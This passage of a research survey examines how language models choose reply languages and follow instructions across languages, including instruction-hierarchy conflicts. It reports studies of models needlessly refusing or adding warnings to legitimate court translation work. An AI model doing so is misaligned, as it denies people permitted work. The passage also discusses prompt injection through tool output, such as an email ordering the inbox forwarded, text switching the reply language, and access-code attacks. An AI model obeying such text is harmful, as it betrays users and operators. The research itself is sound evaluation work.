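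OLA also assumes that each request has one right reply language, whoever sends it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, arguing that an English speaker with limited Korean may write a mostly Korean question and still want the explanation in English. The researchers built synthetic conversation histories that reveal how well each user knows each language, for instance through trouble with idioms, and followed each history with a query that mixes the languages. By their standard, users with limited or working knowledge of their second language should get a reply based on their first, while fully bilingual users should get one in the language that supplies the query's grammar.

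Models mostly ignored the histories. When English speakers with limited Korean sent queries with Korean grammar, EXAONE 3.5 chose a suitable language 2.0% of the time. Across all users, GPT-5.6 Terra chose a suitable language 63.2% of the time when it had to infer the user's background, and 78.2% when the prompt supplied it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ tended to stick to the earlier language, so models can evidently give the history too much weight as well as too little. Choosing between the three readings of our Korean message requires weighting the history correctly.

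Training on the desired replies, followed by reinforcement learning, raised EXAONE's score from 63.7% to 85.4% on users it had not seen. The training also seems to have introduced an error. When fully bilingual users wrote in their second language, the trained model replied in that language only 38.8% of the time, whereas the untrained model generally did. The scoring rule is also debatable. When Jang and colleagues asked 25 Korean–English bilinguals to pick suitable replies, 70.6% of their selections met the rule.

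### When the user speaks instead of typing

A voice assistant may get the language wrong while transcribing speech, before it composes a reply. In *Are you speaking my languages?*, Kim, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied transcription with a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They count a violation whenever the transcript contains a character that doesn't belong to the languages spoken, such as a Korean letter in an English sentence. This misses some errors, since an English word in a German transcript normally isn't counted.

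The researchers gave the model a hint about the speaker's language, which was sometimes wrong. With one-word English recordings and a wrong hint, the firm prompt "Transcribe the following speech segment in [hinted language]" produced violations 22.5% of the time. A softer prompt, which said that the speech might mix the hinted language with others, produced them 2.0% of the time. With correct hints, the firm prompt was only slightly better, at 1.7% against 2.3% for the softer one.

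The soft prompt did not always protect against a wrong hint. When the hint named Korean but the speech was Japanese, violations rose from 1.7% to 40.8%. Fine-tuning on a mixture of right and wrong hints cut that to 14.2%, but raised the rate with correct hints to 6.0%. Training the model to name the language before transcribing gave similar results, with 15.5% violations for wrong hints and 4.6% for correct ones. This training also made transcription less accurate when there was no hint. In Hindi, the word error rate was 29.1%, compared with 11.4% for the original model.

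A voice product should therefore set the reply language separately from the speech recognition language. If the software treats "answer only in English" as a hint that the user speaks English, it may garble the Korean message before it reaches the model that writes the reply.

Models that take in speech and reply in speech also struggle to match the speaker's language or dialect. *DialectS2S* (2026) tested several on two major languages and three Chinese dialects, without telling them which to use. GLM-4-Voice matched the speaker 48.22% of the time on average, with scores for individual languages and dialects ranging from 0% to 97.92%.

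### Keeping other languages out of a reply

A model sometimes starts answering in the right language and then switches to another. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing how the model represents language internally, either through fine-tuning or during generation.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, took the first approach. They noticed that just before a stray Chinese word, the model's internal signal for Chinese was unusually strong. Subtracting that signal reduced the stray Chinese, while subtracting the signal for English had little effect. Their method works as follows:

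1. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, breaks the model's internal activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers compute each feature's average activation on Chinese text minus its average on other languages. The features with the largest differences are the Chinese features.
2. They measure the usual level of each Chinese feature in text in every other language. Call this level α for a given language.
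3. They fine-tune the model with an added penalty. For each Chinese feature with strength f, the penalty on non-Chinese text is max(0, f − α), so it applies only when the feature is stronger than usual. Chinese text is exempt.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this more than halved unintended switching in 23 of 30 combinations of model, language and dataset. The worst case was Gemma-2-2B switching into Korean, which fell from 3.45% of replies to 0.73%. Most starting rates were below 1%, so the typical reduction was less than one percentage point.

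The side effects were small and mixed. Qwen3-8B lost 2.1 points on a test of general knowledge and 2.9 on one of common sense, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.1 and 1.1. Scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, changed by less than a point in all five models.

The second approach, steering, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts its activations as it writes. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, ran translations of the same sentences through a model and found the direction v along which its activations varied most. Because the content was the same, that direction should mostly reflect language. For each new token, the software measures the distance p along v between the activation h and the average, then replaces h with h + s·p·v, where s is a strength the researchers choose by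 trial and error.

The new distance along v is (1 + s)p. Setting s to −1 would erase the language signal, but the best values were nearly all between −2.2 and −5, which reverse and enlarge it. At −5, an activation on the Spanish side moves to the English side, four times as far out. The formula would also move an activation already on the English side to the Spanish side, which may be one reason the method is so sensitive to s.

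The team tested this on talks that began in English and changed language mid-sentence. Without steering, Llama-3.2-1B's continuations scored between 0.59 and 0.81 on an index of language mixing, compared with 0.02 after purely English text. Steering towards English lowered the index to 0.03 for Chinese and 0.01 for Russian and Hindi. For Spanish it fell to 0.11 at the strongest setting.

Steering has more serious drawbacks than fine-tuning. Small changes in s could turn fluent text into repetition, and each pair of languages needed its own search for a good value. Goncharov and colleagues tested only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, steered only towards English, and did not check whether the text kept its meaning. According to *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026), such damage may occur because steering produces the desired language but pushes the activations into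 an unnatural state in other respects. More elaborate techniques may not help. *LangFIR* (2026) reports that in a benchmark of steering methods, simply using the difference between two languages' average activations consistently beat them.

Neither remedy identifies which language the user wants. Steering towards English would help a model obey "answer only in English", but it would favour English just as strongly after the user had changed their mind. It could also interfere when an English reply needs some Korean, such as when the user asks how to write a Korean word.

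## Does an instruction lose force when it is written in one language and the task is in another?

Suppose an operator writes in English that every summary must fit in one sentence, and a customer pastes in a Spanish letter and asks for a summary in Spanish. No other instruction competes with the rule, and nobody changes language mid-conversation. The model could still be less likely to follow the rule simply because the rule is in English and the task is in Spanish.

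The instruction, the material the model works on, and the reply can each be in a different language. Most multilingual tests translate all three together, so a lower score in Spanish may mean that the model misread the instruction or the material, or that it writes less well in Spanish.

### Three languages in one request

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied the three language roles separately in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*. Their benchmark, MTM-Bench, uses English, Spanish and Chinese in each role, which gives 27 combinations. They tested 20 models on 90 short tasks in each combination. The tasks include explaining what an ironic text really means, giving the final value in a notice full of corrections (such as the room where a meeting will now take place), and describing such a change.

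A reply succeeds only if it has the right meaning, is in the right language and obeys an explicit output rule, such as writing a single sentence or avoiding a certain word. On average, models passed each of these checks about 90% of the time, but they passed all three together only 74.5% of the time.

The language of the reply made the largest difference. Success averaged 81.9% for English replies, 71.1% for Spanish and 70.6% for Chinese. Changing the language of the material moved the average by at most 2.9 points, and changing the language of the instruction by at most 1.8. Success was slightly higher with Spanish instructions than with English ones.

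Those averages compare English, Spanish and Chinese instructions, but each one mixes cases where the instruction is in the same language as the rest of the request with cases where it isn't. They therefore don't show that the language of the instruction hardly matters. Zhan and colleagues also grouped the results by which languages match. Every group uses the three languages equally often in each role, so differences between the rows come from the match, not from one language being harder. The figures are percentages.

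| Languages in the request | All three checks | Meaning | Reply language | Output rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the same | 82.9 | 92.0 | 97.5 | 91.0 |
| Only the instruction differs | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.9 | 88.8 |
| Only the material differs | 74.6 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 89.1 |
| Only the reply differs | 69.4 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| All different | 70.5 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 86.4 |

The second row covers the operator with the Spanish-speaking customer. Models do slightly worse there than when everything is in one language. Their success is 3.4 points lower, and they obey the output rule 2.2 points less often.

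The language of the instruction matters more when the material and the reply are in different languages. For a Chinese summary of an English report, the last three rows correspond to asking in Chinese (74.6%), English (69.4%) and Spanish (70.5%), so it is best to ask in the language of the reply. Most of the advantage comes from models replying in the right language more often, but they also obey the output rule more often.

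Models obeyed the output rules in 88.7% of English replies, 87.3% of Spanish replies and 87.8% of Chinese replies, so a rule such as "one sentence" seems to apply about as well to a Chinese reply as to an English one. The large gap between English and the other two languages comes instead from the checks on meaning and language.

The language check is also strict enough to fail a Spanish reply that contains the English phrase "Room 327". When Zhan and colleagues relaxed the check for a subset of the tasks about describing a change, success rose from 55.0% to 63.7% in Spanish but only from 52.5% to 52.7% in Chinese. People do object to replies entirely in the wrong language. For over 90% of the instruction templates in the mixed-language benchmark by Oh and colleagues, at least two native speakers rated a reply in the wrong language as uncomfortable or worse.

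No native Spanish speaker worked on MTM-Bench, so awkward Spanish may have caused some of the failures. All three languages are also high-resource, and a model that reads them about equally well is unlikely to misread a rule because of the language it is written in.

### Rules in a language the model reads less well

*IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) translated the prompts of IFEval, an English test of instruction-following, into 14 Indic languages. Native speakers checked the translations, and the main comparison uses the 321 prompts that passed in every language. Gemini 3 Pro followed every rule in 95.3% of the English prompts and an average of 90.0% of the Indic ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 91.6% and 72.0%.

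Some of these prompts have rules about capital letters. Indic scripts have no capital letters, so the reply has to be in English, and the researchers added "Respond in English" to those prompts before translating them. Models scored 28 points lower on the capital-letter prompts in Hindi than in English, compared with 11 to 16 points lower for other kinds of rule. Across the Indic languages, the Llama and Aya model families lost more than 50 points on the capital-letter prompts, while Google's Gemma family lost 8.

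Some models failed by replying in the language of the prompt, and others replied in English but ignored the rule about capitals. The second failure is clearer evidence of a rule losing force, because these models can write English capitals and did so more reliably when the rule was in English. Jayakumar and colleagues do not say how common each failure was. The comparison also favors English prompts, because a model that receives one will almost never break "Respond in English".

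When prompted in English, Gemma models were 11 points worse at obeying an instruction to reply in another language. They often broke the rule by adding translations or transliterations in parentheses, though a reader might welcome these.

Results from older models show how much depends on whether a model knows the languages involved. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapted IFEval to 30 languages. When a prompt named the language of the reply, models used that language between 58.3% of the time (Llama 3.1 8B) and 95.7% (Aya Expanse 32B). GPT-4o reached 95.4%, but when a Chinese prompt asked for a joke in Swahili only, it told one in Chinese. The Aya model answered in Swahili and passed, although its reply was close to nonsense. In IndicIFEval, the same Aya model scored 70.4% overall with Hindi prompts and 26.5% with Telugu ones. Its skill at choosing the reply language in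 one set of languages evidently did not make it good at following instructions written in another.

IndicIFEval translates the rule and the task together. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) changes only the language of the rule. It uses translation tasks with conditions attached, such as using a glossary's terms, keeping a data file's structure or adopting a certain tone. For the same text and language pair, it writes the instruction in each of seven languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish.

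For the average model, the best and worst instruction languages were 5.4 points apart with one condition and 5.0 points apart with several. Small models varied most. With one condition, the smallest, Qwen3.5 0.8B, scored 47% with English instructions and 36% with Korean ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 90% and 93%. The best and worst of seven scores will differ by chance alone, so the instruction language may have no real effect on Gemini. Readers can't tell from the published scores whether writing the instruction in the language of the reply also helps here, because the scores are averaged over all translation directions.

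These seven languages are all well resourced too. *MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) included some that are not, such as Kyrgyz, Zulu and Quechua. It first gave models a question and its rules entirely in the target language, then gave them the same question and rules in English with a request to reply in the target language. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's average scores, in per cent.

| Target languages | Prompt in the target language | Prompt in English |
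| --- | --- | --- |
| High-resource | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Medium-resource | 58.7 | 67.0 |
| Low-resource | 31.5 | 52.7 |

Here a mismatch between the prompt and the reply raised the score by 21 points in low-resource languages. Both this study and IndicIFEval kept the reply language fixed and found that the English prompt did better, even though a mismatch was harmful in IndicIFEval. GPT-3.5 Turbo could apparently apply many rules to a Zulu reply when the rules were in English, but could not interpret the same rules in Zulu. For a weak model, having the rules in a language it handles well may help far more than mixing languages hurts.

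Current models are unlikely to show a benefit that large. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and Liu and colleagues chose it and Gemini 1.5 Flash for the full experiment because English prompts had worked well with them in a pilot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also an old model, averaged 73.8% in the low-resource languages without help from English. Both the rules and the question were in English, so some of the gain may come from the model understanding the question.

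### What an average over many rules can hide

An operator may care more about one particular rule than about the average. *Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) tested rules one at a time. In the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, Mason found 22 blocks of instructions that he could remove without breaking the tool. He wrote one test message for each block and had Gemini Flash 2.0 translate the system prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish. The test messages stayed in English.

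The averages differ modestly across languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied most, from 85.3% in English to 73.6% in Spanish. DeepSeek V3 varied least, from 79.9% to 75.7%. Mistral Medium 3.1 did worst in English, at 72.6%, and best in Mandarin, at 81.9%.

Scores on individual rules varied far more than the average. Haiku scored 100% in English and 0% in Mandarin on a rule restricting which tools the assistant may use while committing code (saving a set of changes to a project). With 22 rules, a complete failure on one lowers the average by only 4.5 points. Haiku's average was 7.0 points lower in Mandarin than in English, so this one rule could account for most of the difference. Gains on other rules offset some of the losses. On a rule about which tool to use for searches, Haiku rose from 50% in English to 100% in Mandarin, which added 2.3 points to the average. A 7-point drop in the average could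 therefore mean that every rule became slightly less reliable, or that a few stopped working while others improved.

The samples are very small, however. Each score comes from one test message that Mason ran three times. If language made no difference and three of the six trials across two languages passed, all three passes would fall in the same language 10% of the time. The experiment contains 264 comparisons between English and another language (22 rules, three languages and four models), so a few extreme splits could arise by chance. Mason also set the models' randomness to zero, so repeated trials tend to give the same answer and reveal little about how the model would respond to a differently worded request.

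Mason's reporting is also inconsistent. He says in one place that Gemini scored 0% on the commit rule in English and 100% in Mandarin, and in another that it scored 0% in every language. He also gives two figures, 7 and 18, for how many of the 22 tests relied on a model to grade its own output.

The failure in Mandarin seems to depend on wording. When Mason rewrote the commit rule as a list of what was disabled and what was required, Haiku's score in Mandarin rose from 0% to 100%. Across the four models, the variance between languages fell by 81%. The p-value of 0.045 is the lowest this test could produce, because it ranks the rewritten rule against 21 unchanged ones and 1/22 is about 0.045. The rule's scores had also varied widely between languages before the rewrite, so it had more room to improve than most of the others.

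Mason argues that commands carry a different social force in different languages, so operators should state facts ("X: disabled") instead of giving orders ("never use X"). As evidence, he found that removing rules from the English prompt made Haiku less obedient overall, while removing them from the Spanish prompt often made it more obedient. Rewriting three Spanish commands as statements brought back the English pattern.

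His classification of the rules suggests a simpler explanation, which is that conditional rules may be easier to garble in translation. Rules of the form "when X, do Y, not Z" varied 2.9 times as much between languages as plain ones. His examples of plain rules are direct commands such as "Do X", which should also have varied a lot if commands were the problem.

Nobody checked the translations, and two other results look like translation effects. In Spanish, the tool name "Explore" became the ordinary verb "explorar", and Haiku's score on the rule about using that tool fell from 100% to 22%. In the rule about searches, the word "prefer" was bold in Mandarin but not in English, which may be why Haiku did better on that rule in Mandarin.

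In larger tests, machine translation seems to do less damage. Zeng and colleagues compared machine-translated prompts with versions adapted to the local language and culture. The differences were minimal in Arabic and Chinese, and in Yoruba the average rose from 19.8% to 22.1% with the adapted prompts. But a translation that is good on average can still get the operator's most important rule wrong, so it makes sense to test each important rule with several different requests in each language before deploying a translated system prompt.

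### One system prompt for many languages

Operators can avoid translation by using one English system prompt for every language. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, compared this with translating the prompt into the language of each question. They used 1,000 system prompts, five languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi) and three open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

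English system prompts did slightly worse on all of the study's four measures. Average accuracy was lower, and models gave the same answer in every language less often. Accuracy and reply length also varied more between languages, and both increases in variation were statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss marginal and think the convenience of a single prompt may justify it. However, they measured whether models correctly answered questions on academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgement, not whether the models followed the system prompt.

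They also searched automatically for English prompts that work well across languages. Testing every candidate in full was impractical, so they first trained a small model to predict how a system prompt would score. Over 25 rounds, the software then generated new prompts from a stock of phrases and kept the most promising. Half of the score was average accuracy, and the rest rewarded similar results across languages. The best prompts improved the measures by 5 to 10%.

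This method would suit an operator who wants correct answers better than one who wants the model to follow rules. Instructions about role, style and behaviour tended to lower accuracy, and the optimised prompts contained fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues give "answer like Shakespeare" as an example of a redundant instruction. If an operator's rule about tone lowers accuracy, a search like this one could drop it. To preserve such rules, the search would have to include obedience to them in its score.

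*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on matching the language of the system prompt to that of the request. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models to draft translations and summaries of rulings, some of which describe violent or sexual offences in detail. Models sometimes refuse this legitimate work or add unrequested warnings. The study tested whether a system prompt could prevent this, using versions in German, French, Italian and English.

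With Llama 3.3 70B, a single sentence telling the model that it was an assistant at the court halved the refusal rate. A much longer prompt explicitly told it to reproduce disturbing content without refusing or adding warnings, but this mainly reduced the warnings and had only a moderate effect on refusals. Refusals fell further when the system prompt was in the same language as the request, while matching the languages had a less clear effect on warnings.

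This is weak evidence for translating the system prompt. The researchers tested one model on 500 requests, half of which they chose because those requests had previously triggered a refusal or a warning. They ran each system prompt once per request, even though their repeated trials had shown that about 27% of the variation in refusals and warnings was random. They say a larger analysis would have to confirm the effects.

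The language of the user's own instruction also mattered, and the evidence for this effect is stronger. Wuhrmann and colleagues used no system prompt, asked for the same passages in the same output language, and changed only the language of the instruction. Writing it in the language of the passage instead of the language of the reply multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. A 5% chance of refusal would rise to about 8% and 12%, respectively.

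As in MTM-Bench, models in the Swiss experiment did the job more often when the instruction was in the language of the reply. Every instruction in that experiment was in the language of either the reply or the passage, so the benefit could come from matching the reply or from avoiding the passage's language. MTM-Bench also tested instructions in a third language, and models did hardly better with those than with instructions in the language of the material (70.5% against 69.4%). At least for MTM-Bench's ordinary office tasks, the advantage seems to come from matching the reply.

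## Which instruction wins when two conflict and are in different languages?

An operator's English system prompt may require three bullet points in every answer, while a user asks in Spanish for one continuous paragraph. The model can't do both. Its choice could depend on who gave each instruction or on the language of each instruction.

### Why priority should follow the source

The instruction hierarchy should settle this in the operator's favour. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a training dataset from OpenAI, describes the hierarchy as a policy that ranks the sources of instructions by trust. Tool output ranks below the operator and the user. It is what a program returns when the model uses it, such as a web page, an email or a file.

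Tool output ranks lowest because it is material for the task, and anyone may have written it. If a user asks for a summary of their emails and one email contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the model should not obey that order. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) discusses an exception, in which an operator tells the model to obey a particular tool, such as a program that checks permissions. The tool then has authority because the operator delegated it, so a document in tool output that merely claims such authority has none.

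Language plays no part in this ranking. If English instructions outranked Hindi ones, an operator who wrote in Hindi would have less control over their product than one who wrote in English. Someone who put malicious instructions on a web page could also gain influence over a model by writing them in the higher-ranked language.

The hierarchy does not settle conflicts between two messages from the same user, because both have the same rank. For example, it does not determine whether a word limit set in Spanish still applies after the user asks in English for more detail. The experiments below concern operators' rules and text from tools.

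### Measuring how much of a rule remains

Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether language affects which instruction takes priority in practice. Their benchmark, XIH-Bench, which appeared in July 2026, keeps the task and the contradiction the same and varies the languages of the two instructions. It uses English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese, which gives 36 ordered pairs, including six with both instructions in the same language. The researchers tested every pair in three settings: system prompt against user, system prompt against tool output, and user against tool output.

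There are four kinds of conflict:

| Kind | Higher-priority instruction | Lower-priority instruction | How the researchers score it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format | For example, use exactly three bullet points | Use exactly five numbered points | Software checks the format |
| Task | Translate a passage into Korean | Answer a question about the passage | Software checks for overlap with a Korean reference translation |
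| Access | Grant access only if the user gives the right code | An attack that tries to get access without the code | The model must not grant access, reveal the code or repeat its instructions |
| Persona | Adopt one character | Adopt a different character | GPT-5-mini judges which character the model's self-introduction matches |

In the reference condition, the model receives only the higher-priority instruction. In the conflict condition, it also receives a contradictory instruction. Three of the four kinds of test have 100 items for each combination of language pair, setting and condition, which gives 21,600 cases each. The access tests have 14,094 cases, because an access attempt without an attack contains only a code, so it has no second language to vary. The total is 78,894 cases.

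The reference condition addresses a problem that Guo and colleagues also describe, which is that a model may break a rule because it cannot follow it, not because it obeyed someone else. A model that can't produce exactly three bullet points in Hindi would fail with or without a conflict. Moon and colleagues therefore report a hierarchy compliance rate:

hierarchy compliance rate = score in the conflict condition ÷ score in the reference condition

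For example, with an English system prompt and messages from the user in French, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97.2% in the reference condition and 48.4% in the conflict condition. Its compliance rate was 48.4 ÷ 97.2, or about 50%, so the French contradiction cost it half its performance. When the languages trade places, the result is much worse:

| System prompt | User | Reference score | Conflict score | Compliance rate |
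| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 97.4% | 36.9% | 38% |
| English | French | 97.2% | 48.4% | 50% |
| French | English | 95.9% | 21.0% | 22% |
| French | French | 96.7% | 25.5% | 26% |

The model followed the French rules almost perfectly when nothing contradicted them. These four rows would have been nearly identical in a test without conflicts, like the tests in the previous section.

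A model can have a high compliance rate and still break a rule nearly half the time. If it follows the rule 60% of the time without a conflict and 54% of the time with one, its rate is 90%. The rate can also exceed 100% when a model does slightly better with a conflict than without one, as GPT-5 did for some language pairs. Moon and colleagues treat this as a minor artefact of scores near the ceiling. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, use the same ratio and regard values over 100% as a sign of over-defence, an undesirable side effect of training.

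### Which languages carry more weight

On average across the 13 models, English was the strongest language for the higher-priority instruction and the hardest to override when used for the lower-priority one. The contrast was clearest with Hindi, where the average compliance rate was 60.9% when the English instruction had priority and 50.6% when the Hindi one did.

Moon and colleagues explain this as two effects of the same skill. A model that readily follows English instructions will enforce an English rule well, but it will also have trouble ignoring an English instruction when it should. In the format tests, the six models with a reported breakdown averaged 77.0% compliance when the lower-priority demand was in Hindi and 66.3% when it was in English. The access tests are an exception, since higher-priority rules worked best in Hindi (54.0%) and worst in French (45.5%).

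English often has an advantage, but not in every model. In the full results, English was the strongest higher-priority language in seven of the 13 models and the hardest to override in eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rate was 71.0% when the higher-priority instruction was in English and no more than 59.7% when it was in any other language. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B was highest when that instruction was in Chinese, at 25.2%, compared with 20% to 21% for the other languages. For Mistral-Small, from the French company Mistral, the rate was highest with German (40.6%) and lowest with Hindi and Chinese (both 30.5%).

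Moon and colleagues argue that Chinese in Qwen3-30B and European languages in Mistral-Small have "implicit authority", meaning that instructions in these languages are unusually effective in the higher-priority position and unusually hard to override in the lower-priority one. They attribute this to specialization, because the developers emphasise the models' strength in those languages.

The evidence is reasonably good for the higher position but weak for the lower one. Both models overrode Hindi instructions far more easily than any others, which raises the average used as a comparison for the favoured languages. In Qwen3-30B, English and Spanish instructions were actually harder to override than Chinese ones. In Mistral-Small, English was the hardest to override, and the published percentages can be reproduced only by grouping English with Hindi and Chinese as non-European.

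Two smaller Mistral models, Ministral-8B and Ministral-14B, also fit the explanation badly. In each, Chinese was the strongest language in the higher position and the hardest to override in the lower one. Specialization may still matter, but a developer's advertised languages don't reliably predict which language will carry extra weight, so an operator has to test the particular model.

GPT-5 hardly had this problem. Its average compliance rate ranged from 96.1% to 98.4% depending on the language of the higher-priority instruction, and from 96.6% to 97.7% depending on the language of the lower-priority one. These are averages over several language pairs and all three settings, and individual results could be lower. For example, the rate was 88.8% when a Spanish user message contradicted a Chinese system prompt.

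Larger models were not consistently better. The Llama models' compliance rates changed little between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, although the largest was much better at following instructions when there was no conflict. Qwen's larger model did worse than its smaller one.

Newer models often handle conflicts well. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations, including several from 2026, which on average followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 97.8% across system and tool conflicts combined, while the weakest configuration scored 32.9%. However, their benchmark doesn't vary the languages of the two instructions. Language can make less difference when a model's overall score is high, but GPT-5's result for Chinese and Spanish shows that a model with a good average can still do worse on a particular language pair.

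### Does a change of language help the lower-priority instruction?

In XIH-Bench, a user's message was generally less likely to override an operator's conflicting rule when the two were in different languages. Compliance with the rule was on average 3.0 percentage points higher than when both were in the same language, and 12 of the 13 models showed an increase. Moon and colleagues call this the Language Boundary Effect.

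The result held for all 15 possible language pairs. For each pair, the researchers averaged both directions, such as English over Hindi and Hindi over English, and subtracted the average of the two single-language results. The differences ranged from 2.2 to 4.0 points. The effect is hard to attribute to a general weakness in one language, because each language appears equally often in each position on both sides of the subtraction.

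The advantage was 2.4 points in a separate analysis of individual test items that adjusted for the languages, the model, the setting and the kind of conflict. It was 4.1 points for format conflicts and 3.1 for task conflicts, but there was no detectable advantage for personas or for OpenAI's models. This calculation excludes the access tests because their reference condition has no second language.

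The 3.0-point average also combines very different settings. Compliance was 6.2 points higher across languages in conflicts between a user and a tool, but only 1.6 points higher in conflicts between a system prompt and a user, and 1.3 points higher in those between a system prompt and a tool.

Conflicts between operator and user instructions matter most for the question of switching languages. The closest comparison to a switch keeps the system prompt in one language and changes only the user's language. The table below gives average compliance rates for the 13 models, calculated from the published results for each language pair.

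| Language of the system prompt | User contradicts it in the same language | User contradicts it in another language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 45.9% | 49.2% |
| German | 46.3% | 47.2% |
| Chinese | 45.3% | 47.0% |
| French | 42.0% | 44.4% |
| Spanish | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| Hindi | 42.1% | 41.7% |

For the average model, then, a user gains nothing by contradicting the system prompt in another language, except perhaps when the prompt is in Hindi, where the difference is tiny. The more serious problem is that all these rates are below 50%, so a contradiction usually overrode the operator's rule whatever language it was in, though many of the models are small.

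Some models do behave as feared. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a system prompt in one of the five non-English languages, its compliance rate averaged 28% if the user contradicted the prompt in the same language and 21% if the user did so in English. The rate dropped in all five languages. English has such a strong effect on this model that it outweighs any benefit from a difference in language.

GPT-5 also did slightly worse in this setting when the two instructions were in different languages, averaging 93.4% against 96.2% when they were in the same language. In the language-switching experiment by Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, GPT-5 had the clearest loss of any model when a user returned to English. The two results may be unrelated, since that experiment contained no deliberate conflict between an operator and a user. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the strongest models share the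 advantage found in the average model.

When a user's instruction conflicted with text from a tool, compliance averaged 62.0% if the two were in different languages and 55.7% if they were in the same language. This advantage offers little protection against a deliberate attack, because an attacker who knows that a website's visitors mostly use assistants in Spanish can write the malicious text in Spanish.

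### Why a language boundary might help

Moon and colleagues suggest that a difference in language helps a model identify the source of each instruction. The model may blend the two instructions if the system prompt and the user's message are both in English, but if one is in German, the language is an extra cue that they are separate. This is plausible if models process different languages in partly separate ways.

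Two observations fit the idea. Models that are worse at following the hierarchy tend to gain more from the language difference. The average advantage was under 1% of the same-language rate for OpenAI's models but about 16% for Mistral's. Earlier research found that models resist conflicting instructions better when developers build a marker of each text's source into the model's input. But no experiment has shown that the language difference works as such a marker. Researchers could test this by labelling the sources more clearly in some other way, which should shrink the advantage of different languages if the explanation is right.

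The experiment also doesn't show whether the advantage would persist in an ordinary conversation. Most cases have a single turn, so the model receives both instructions at nearly the same time and doesn't have to follow a rule over several replies. The conflicts are also explicit, whereas a user who switches from Spanish to English usually isn't trying to cancel an earlier instruction and may just not repeat it. The results therefore count against the idea that a new language gives a user extra authority over the operator, but they are much less informative about whether a model will overlook an old rule that nobody has challenged.

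McCauley and colleagues also leave out conversations with several user turns because such a test is hard to design. The designers would have to specify how a user or operator may legitimately update an instruction, and how earlier actions affect what the model should do later. Otherwise, a lower score might reflect a longer or harder task instead of a weaker instruction hierarchy.

Translation is another possible source of error in XIH-Bench. GPT-5.2 translated all the material except the reading passages, which already existed in many languages, and people then reviewed the translations. A command that sounded less forceful in Hindi than in English could explain part of the difference between those two languages. It would be less likely to explain the advantage of different languages, because each language appears equally often in the two groups.

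### When the conflict is about the reply language

An operator and a user may also disagree about which language the model should answer in. Unlike the cases above, this conflict can arise even when both instructions are written in English.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six types of formatting conflict, including one over the language of the response. One instruction required a response in English, the other required one in French, and both ruled out any other language. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and tested both arrangements.

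The six models tested are now old, and most handled the conflicts badly. Given only one formatting instruction, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the user contradicted the system prompt, the models followed only the system prompt in 9.6% to 45.8% of responses on average, depending on the model. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did best overall and were particularly good at handling conflicts over language and capital letters. When the conflict was over language, Qwen2.5-7B always followed the user.

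Some individual replies were odd in ways the averages don't show. In one test in *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), the user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a blog post about a trip to Japan, and the system prompt and the user demanded different languages. When the system prompt demanded French and the user demanded English, the model apologised in English that it could respond only in French, then wrote the post in French. When the system prompt demanded English and the user demanded French, it apologised in French that it couldn't write a post only in French, and offered to write one in English.

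In both cases the model seems to have recognised that the system prompt should decide the language of the post, but it explained this in the language the user had demanded, which broke the operator's ban on any other language. Under Geng and colleagues' scoring rule, a mixed reply obeys neither instruction. A user who doesn't read French might well prefer the English apology to a reply entirely in French.

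Two examples from a small model can't show how often such replies occur, but they suggest that a test should record more than which instruction won. A reply may follow the operator, follow the user, or follow the operator after a short explanation in the user's language. An operator who would welcome the explanation should allow it in the system prompt, because a literal reading of "no other language is allowed" forbids it.

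Zeng also tried to make the model favour the system prompt by altering its internal activations. In a handful of examples, this seemed to push the model towards following instructions from any source. With the French system prompt, the altered model wrote in English that it could respond only in French and offered to write the post, but did not write it.

Text from a tool has the least authority, but it can also change the reply language. In one test by McCauley and colleagues, the user requested an ordinary task and the tool output contained an instruction to answer in a different language. Models resisted that instruction only 45.9% of the time on average. In another test, they resisted an instruction to close other people's support tickets 94.0% of the time. Models may have learned to guard against harmful actions more carefully than against changes of language or format. An assistant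 asked in English to summarise an email could reply in French because the sender included an instruction to do so.

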